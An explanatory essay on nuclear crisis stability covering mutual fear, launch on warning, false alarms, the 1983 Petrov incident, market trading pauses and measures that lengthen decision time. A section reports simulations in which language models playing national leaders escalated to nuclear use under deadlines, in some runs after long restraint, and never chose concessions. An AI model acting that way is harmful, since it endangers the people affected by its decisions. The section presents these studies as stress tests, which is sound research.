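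Suppose two states can each strike or wait, and a first strike by either could destroy most of the other's missiles. The invented figures below are one state's losses, and the other state's are the same with the roles reversed.

| | The other side waits | The other side strikes |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 0 | 100 |
| Strike | 30 | 80 |

If a state is sure that the other will wait, it loses 30 by striking and nothing by waiting. If it is sure that the other will strike, striking as well reduces its loss from 100 to 80. In the forced-choice formula, F is therefore 30 and M is 20, so the threshold for striking is 30 / (30 + 20), or 60%. Both states waiting, with no losses, and both striking, with losses of 80 each, are stable outcomes because neither state gains by changing its choice alone.

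*Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2009) describes such games as *stag hunts*, in which mutual fear can turn into conflict, and contrasts them with games of *chicken*, which model deterrence. If each side lost 110 instead of 80 when both struck, expecting an attack would be a reason to hold back. Showing readiness to fight can therefore prevent an attack in chicken but provoke one in a stag hunt, and a state may not know which game its opponent thinks it is playing.

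The multiplier appears when each side is unsure how easily the other takes fright. Suppose each gives a 10% chance that the other will attack whatever happens. The remaining 90% of possible opponents would prefer peace. A share s of these would strike out of fear, with thresholds spread evenly between 0% and 100%, and the rest would never strike first. At first, each side expects an attack with 10% probability. But some opponents would strike at that level of fear, which raises the probability, which frightens more of them. The probability settles at:

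10% / (1 − 0.9 × s)

| Share of peaceful opponents who might strike out of fear | First estimate | After one round of reasoning | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10% | 14.5% | 18% |
| 80% | 10% | 17% | 36% |
| 100% | 10% | 19% | 100% |

In the last row, a 10% chance of real hostility is enough to make war certain. Each row now has only one stable outcome. Baliga and Sjöström work out general conditions under which uncertainty about the other side's losses has this effect.

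Fear also reduces the evidence a state needs before it acts. To raise the probability of attack from 10% to the 60% threshold, a sensor warning must have a likelihood ratio of 13.5. If mutual fear has already raised the probability to 18%, a ratio of about 7 is enough to trigger a strike, even though the losses are the same.

### Minutes to decide whether to launch

*Launch on warning* means firing nuclear missiles after sensors report an attack but before the attacking warheads arrive. It combines most of the difficulties in the earlier sections. Nobody can recall a ballistic missile after launch, real attacks are extremely rare, and the defender must decide while the enemy missiles are in flight.

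A missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. Infrared satellites can detect its exhaust within about a minute of launch, and ground radars can confirm it several minutes later, once it rises above their horizon. Bruce Blair, a former US launch officer and expert on nuclear command, said that the American warning crew had about three minutes to give a first assessment. If the crew judges the threat credible, officers brief the president on the options in an emergency conference. After the president decides, officers still need a few minutes to transmit the order and launch the missiles.

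That leaves the president perhaps ten minutes. A launch from a submarine near the coast would leave less. In his memoir, Ronald Reagan complained of having six minutes to decide how to respond to a blip on a radar screen.

Most of these warnings are false for the same reason as most of the reactor's first alarms. A 1980 US Senate report by Gary Hart and Barry Goldwater found that officers had to evaluate 147 alarms as possible attacks in 18 months, or about 98 a year. If a real attack came once a century, only about one such alarm in 9,800 would be real. Reaching a 60% threshold would then take further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 15,000. Sensors that share even a few errors can't supply evidence that strong, however many of them agree.

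A crisis can lower the evidence needed to justify a launch. If leaders believe that an attack has a 1% chance of coming this week, and about two false alarms occur each week, roughly one alarm in 200 is real, and a likelihood ratio of about 300 is enough. An alarm that officers would dismiss in a quiet month could therefore justify a launch in a tense one, even though the sensors are no more reliable.

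### False alarms that outlast the decision time

Most false alarms are harmless because officers find the cause in time. In the model in *Accidental Nuclear War*, by Michael Wallace, Brian Crissey and Linn Sennott (1986), a false alarm becomes dangerous if officers take longer to resolve it than the time leaders have to decide.

A simple version needs three numbers: how many serious false alarms occur each year, the average time m that officers need to resolve one, and the time T available. If an alarm is equally likely to be resolved in each minute, however long it has already lasted, then:

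dangerous alarms per year = alarms per year × e^(−T/m)

Here e is about 2.718. The table uses invented resolution times and 100 serious alarms a year, close to the Senate's count.

| Time to resolve an alarm | Unresolved after 6 minutes | Unresolved after 12 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute on average | One every 4 years | One every 1,600 years |
| 2 minutes on average | 5 a year | One every 4 years |
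| 1 minute on average, but 30 minutes for 1 alarm in 100 | About 1 a year | 2 every 3 years |

Doubling the decision time makes dangerous alarms about 400 times rarer in the first row but removes only about a third of them in the last row, because the remaining alarms have persistent causes that six more minutes seldom reveal. Extra minutes therefore help most when officers can use them to consult an independent source.

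An unresolved alarm need not lead to a launch, since leaders may decide to wait. Anthony Barrett, Seth Baum and Kelly Hostetler accounted for this decision in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (2013), estimating how often crises and false alarms occur and how likely leaders are to launch in response. Their 90% ranges for the yearly probability of such a war ran from about 0.001% to 7%, depending partly on whether an alarm could lead to a launch outside a crisis.

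The top of that range is 7,000 times the bottom, and history rules out little of it. At 7% a year, the chance of getting through 30 years without a war would be about 11%, so 30 peaceful years are evidence against the highest figure but hardly help to choose between 0.001% and 1%. The main unknown is how a leader would respond to a convincing false alarm with no time left, and nobody has data on that. The model is more useful for comparing remedies than for estimating the risk.

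### The Soviet alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were very tense because Soviet forces had shot down a South Korean airliner less than four weeks earlier. Stanislav Petrov, the duty officer at the warning centre near Moscow, reported a false alarm to his superiors. No missiles arrived. Investigators later attributed the signals to sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

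Petrov said afterward that he had expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, that the satellite system was new, and that radar had not confirmed the launches. The size of the attack was useful evidence because it did not depend on whether the satellites worked. Suppose 1% of real attacks would begin with so few missiles, while half of all false alarms would look this small. A report of five missiles would then be 50 times as likely in a false alarm as in a real attack. Petrov was still far from certain, and thirty years later he told the BBC that the odds had been about even.

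People disagree about how close the false alarm came to causing a launch. Petrov could not fire missiles himself, and his job was to pass an assessment up the chain of command. In 2006, Russia's mission to the United Nations said that a decision to launch a nuclear strike required confirmation from several systems, including ground radars. On this account, the radars would have exposed the error a few minutes later even if Petrov had reported an attack.

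Blair thought the danger was greater, because by 1983 the whole Soviet system expected an attack and was prepared to retaliate quickly. A confirmed warning from Petrov would have taken up several of the minutes the leaders had to decide, and made them think an attack was more likely before the radar result arrived. The two accounts can both be partly right, since the formal rules required a second source but nobody knows whether frightened leaders would have waited for it. The incident is good evidence that a serious false alarm can reach the people who must assess it, but much weaker evidence about the probability of a launch.

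### Why states keep a prompt-launch option

The argument for being able to launch silo-based missiles quickly is that it makes an attack less likely, so leaders may never have to do it. An enemy knows where the silos are. If it expects the missiles to stay in them until its own warheads arrive, it may believe that a surprise attack would disarm its opponent, but it can't count on destroying missiles that might be launched first.

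Supporters add that a president who has the option does not have to use it. In guidance issued in 2013, the US government told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce the role of launching under attack in its plans, but kept the ability to do so. Russia's published doctrine lists reliable data about incoming ballistic missiles among the conditions under which Russia may use nuclear weapons.

The argument against this option is that a false alarm can trigger a launch just as a real attack can. The option also matters less to a country whose other forces would survive an attack. If its submarines can retaliate hours later, waiting during a real attack loses the silo-based missiles but not the ability to respond, whereas launching on a false alarm starts a nuclear war. The harm from waiting (M) is then small compared with the harm from a mistaken launch (F), so the threshold for launching should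 be very high.

In *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, a 1960 article for Air Force Magazine, Schelling wanted strategic forces that could survive an attack, so that they did not have to go off "like a match in a fireworks factory". The disagreement therefore depends largely on whether an enemy believes that enough submarines, and enough of the command system, would survive. A state that doubts this has a stronger case for prompt launch, but its opponent then has more reason to fear a mistake.

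### Language models in simulated nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested how AI systems behave in such crises by having language models play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games, and each model played one of these against a copy of itself. Twelve games had a deadline, and nine were open-ended but limited to 40 turns.

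In each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which could differ. Neither could see the other's choices until both had committed. The models picked actions from verbal descriptions, but Payne scored each action on a scale from 0 (returning to the starting position) to 1,000 (all-out nuclear war). Nuclear signalling began at 125 and the use of tactical nuclear weapons at 450. A threat of strategic nuclear attack scored 850.

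GPT-5.2 changed most under a deadline. Its median peak was 175 in open-ended games and 900 in deadline games. It lost all four open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with a deadline. Claude's median peak stayed around 850 in both conditions, but it won all six open-ended games and two of six with a deadline.

One game shows how the change could surprise an opponent. GPT-5.2 acted with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini predicted that this would continue. On turn 13, GPT-5.2 had written that time pressure might bias it towards worst-case interpretations. On turn 19, it chose a large campaign of tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as controlled and limited to military targets.

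The contrast in peaks is too sharp to be chance. GPT-5.2's peaks were all at or below 450 without a deadline and all at or above 450 with one. The win rates, none of four without a deadline and six of eight with one, are less conclusive, because a split at least that uneven would occur about 6% of the time even if deadlines made no difference.

The games don't show that the deadline caused the change. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as a fight for the regime's survival or fear of a first strike, while GPT-5.2's open-ended games concerned alliances and shifts in power. Fear of a first strike could produce more escalation even with unlimited turns. A cleaner test would run the same scenario many times, changing only whether the game had a known final turn.

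A final turn also differs from having little time to think. The models could reason for as long on the last turn as on the first, but the opponent could not respond afterward. The rules also generally gave territory to the side that took the more extreme action. A model that was losing on the last turn therefore had a strong incentive to escalate. This makes the result more relevant to a leader who fears imminent defeat than to one who has six minutes to judge an alarm.

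Payne also included accidents, which had a 5% to 15% chance of occurring when a model chose a nuclear-level action. An accident replaced that action with one that was one to three steps more extreme, and only the side responsible knew it was an accident. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, counts 46 accidents in the 21 games and objects that accidents could only escalate the conflict. Two of the three all-out nuclear wars resulted from accidents after GPT-5.2 had chosen actions at 725 and 950, and Gemini chose the third deliberately.

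Replacing those two results with the actions GPT-5.2 had chosen lowers its deadline median from 900 to about 788. The accident rule therefore inflated the peak but can't explain most of the rise from 175. The scale also ranks a threat of strategic attack above a real campaign of tactical strikes, so a peak of 900 need not mean more destruction than one of 725.

Most worryingly, with or without a deadline, no model in any of the 21 games chose any of the eight options for making concessions, which ranged from a minimal one to surrender. When a model used or threatened nuclear weapons, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. Payne suggests that training gives GPT-5.2 a preference for restraint, which the threat of certain defeat can overcome. This explanation fits the model's behaviour, but he had no access to the training and could not test it. Newer models have since replaced all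 three.

### Have other experiments found the same?

No one appears to have directly replicated Payne's games. The closest experiments change too many things at once to confirm or refute the effect of a deadline, but they help narrow down the cause.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) simulated a crisis between two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute. The AI players avoided war, and did so again when one side, Red, received new tactical nuclear weapons. When Red was given the explicit objective of settling the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. League and Dawson suggest that a game's objective may matter more than a model's disposition. They ran each version only a few times and, unlike Payne, let players describe their own moves, so they don't claim to know which difference mattered.

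Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, asked nine models to choose a move in the final round of a game in which only their side had nuclear weapons. With English instructions, Claude Opus 4.6 launched in 90% of runs when it was losing badly, and in none when the sides were level or it was winning. GPT-5.2 launched every time, even when it was winning. Launching was always the best move under the rules, because it guaranteed victory and the opponent could not retaliate. Because every decision came in the final round, the experiment can't show how a deadline changes the choice.

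*AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, describes separate simulations in which first use of nuclear weapons tended to come when a side was about to lose a conventional war, rather than when the state itself was about to collapse. If imminent defeat is the cause, a deadline may raise escalation mainly by making defeat certain. That would also fit the earlier finding that telling agents a task was urgent had no clear effect, because nothing bad happened to those agents if they waited.

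Wording affects some models even in a single question. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) put 151 scenarios to eight models and collected about 380,000 answers. The escalation scenarios sometimes included added sentences saying that the state's survival was in danger and a nuclear strike was possible. These sentences raised the share of nuclear threats or strikes for three of the eight models. Overall, that share ranged from 8% to 23% depending on the model, and nearly all of it was threats.

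Jensen and colleagues also asked every question five times. All five answers agreed for only 43% of the escalation prompts, so a single game is weak evidence of how a model behaves. In *Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026), which simulated a dispute over Greenland, all eight models escalated more when the wording emphasised coercion, while wording about legal norms and self-determination strongly reduced escalation. Neither study tested deadlines.

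Matlin (2026), in *Position*, argues that nobody should use games run by language models to inform crisis policy without a safety case that others can audit, but he accepts the games as stress tests of the models. Treated as a stress test, Payne's results are a reason to test both with and without a deadline any model that advises on a crisis, because restraint in one condition did not predict restraint in the other.

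### Five seconds in the futures market

Financial markets offer better evidence about slowing down automated opponents, because trading programs already react to one another faster than people can follow. In the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within about half an hour. According to a report by the US Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, a large trader began selling futures contracts worth about $4.1 billion, using a program that based the pace of its sales on trading volume, without regard to price or time.

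Fast trading programs bought many of these contracts and quickly resold them to each other. This raised trading volume, which led the first program to sell faster. In one 14-second period, the fast programs traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. The price fell by more than 5% in less than five minutes.

At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and then began to rise. Many individual shares had no such pause and kept falling, and some traded for a cent. The timing suggests that the pause helped, but futures and shares had different buyers, so this was not a controlled comparison. Researchers still disagree about how much the first seller, the fast traders and a trader later convicted of placing deceptive orders each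 contributed to the crash.

Regulators then introduced five-minute pauses for individual shares that moved by 10% within five minutes, and later replaced them with price limits that can trigger a pause. Trading across the whole US stock market also stops for 15 minutes if the market falls by 7%, which happened four times in March 2020.

Pauses can also cause the rush they are meant to prevent. In January 2016, China introduced a 15-minute trading halt after a 5% fall in share prices and closed the market for the day after a 7% fall. Traders who expected a closure had a reason to sell before it and to fear that others would sell first, the same incentive as in the reciprocal fear of attack. The market closed early on two days in the first week, and regulators suspended the rule. The two thresholds were close together, and prices were already falling for other reasons, so the rule probably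 explains only part of the decline.

On 24 August 2015, nearly 1,300 separate trading pauses in US shares and funds made it hard for traders to work out what the funds were worth. A pause gives people time to decide what to do, but it can also cut off the prices they need to make that decision.

### Lengthening the time to decide

An exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, but no authority can halt rival states in the same way. They therefore need forces or agreements that make it safe for each of them to wait.

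Forces that can survive an attack, such as missiles on submarines, do this without the opponent's consent. Suppose both states in the first example acquire them. Striking first now loses 90, because the other side can retaliate. Being struck while waiting loses 95, and both striking loses 92. The threshold for striking rises from 60% to 90 / (90 + 3), or 97%. If the prior chance of attack is 10%, a warning would need a likelihood ratio of 270 instead of 13.5 to justify striking. The state can also wait until warheads arrive, because a sensor fault cannot imitate their arrival for long.

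Submarines help only if someone survives to give them orders, so leaders who expect an attack on the command system may still feel pressure to act quickly. The benefit would also shrink if an opponent learned to track the submarines, or if leaders merely believed it had.

Cutting the number of missiles can work against this aim. *The strategy of conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) points out that a high limit on missiles may protect against surprise attack better than a low one. Suppose each attacking missile destroys one enemy missile 80% of the time, and a state needs ten survivors to deter an attack. If each side has 20 missiles and one side fires all of its missiles at the other's, four of the victim's survive. If each has 200, 40 survive. A high limit also makes cheating less useful. Twenty hidden missiles would reduce the survivors from four to about one under the lower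 limit, but only from 40 to 37 under the higher one. However, any war that did occur under the higher limit would be far worse.

Shared warning data could resolve some false alarms. In 2000, the United States and Russia agreed to set up a joint centre in Moscow for exchanging data on missile launches, but it never opened. The value of the data depends on how easily the sender could fake it. A denial over a telephone hotline provides almost no evidence either way, because an attacker would also deny the attack. Continuous data from many sensors is harder to fake, especially if it has been accurate for years, but states are reluctant to reveal what their sensors can and can't detect.

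The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to announce ballistic missile tests to each other at least a day ahead. Such notice helps only if it reaches the people watching the screens. In January 1995, Norway had told Russia about the launch of a scientific rocket, but the message did not reach the radar crew. The alarm reached President Boris Yeltsin, whose aides activated the case used to authorise a nuclear launch.

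A more ambitious measure is for both sides to agree to build a delay into their weapons, for example by storing warheads away from missiles so that a launch takes hours or days. This would make it impossible to fire on a ten-minute warning. But in a crisis each side might fear that the other was secretly putting its warheads back, and whichever finished first would have a brief advantage. A race to rearm would take days instead of minutes, which leaves more time for talks, but the fear behind it would be the same. The delay is safest when each side also has submarines that could retaliate, because neither would then gain much by finishing first.

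Schelling (2005) argued in *Reciprocal measures for arms stabilization*, a reprint of a 1960 essay, that a state can cooperate with an enemy against surprise attack and still maintain a strong national defence. Making an opponent's forces safer from a first strike gives that opponent less reason to launch on a false alarm. This reverses the usual aim of military competition, and it is easier to accept for submarines and warning radars than for weapons that could also win a war. Survivable forces remain the most dependable of these measures because a state can adopt them alone and they work even if the opponent breaks every agreement.
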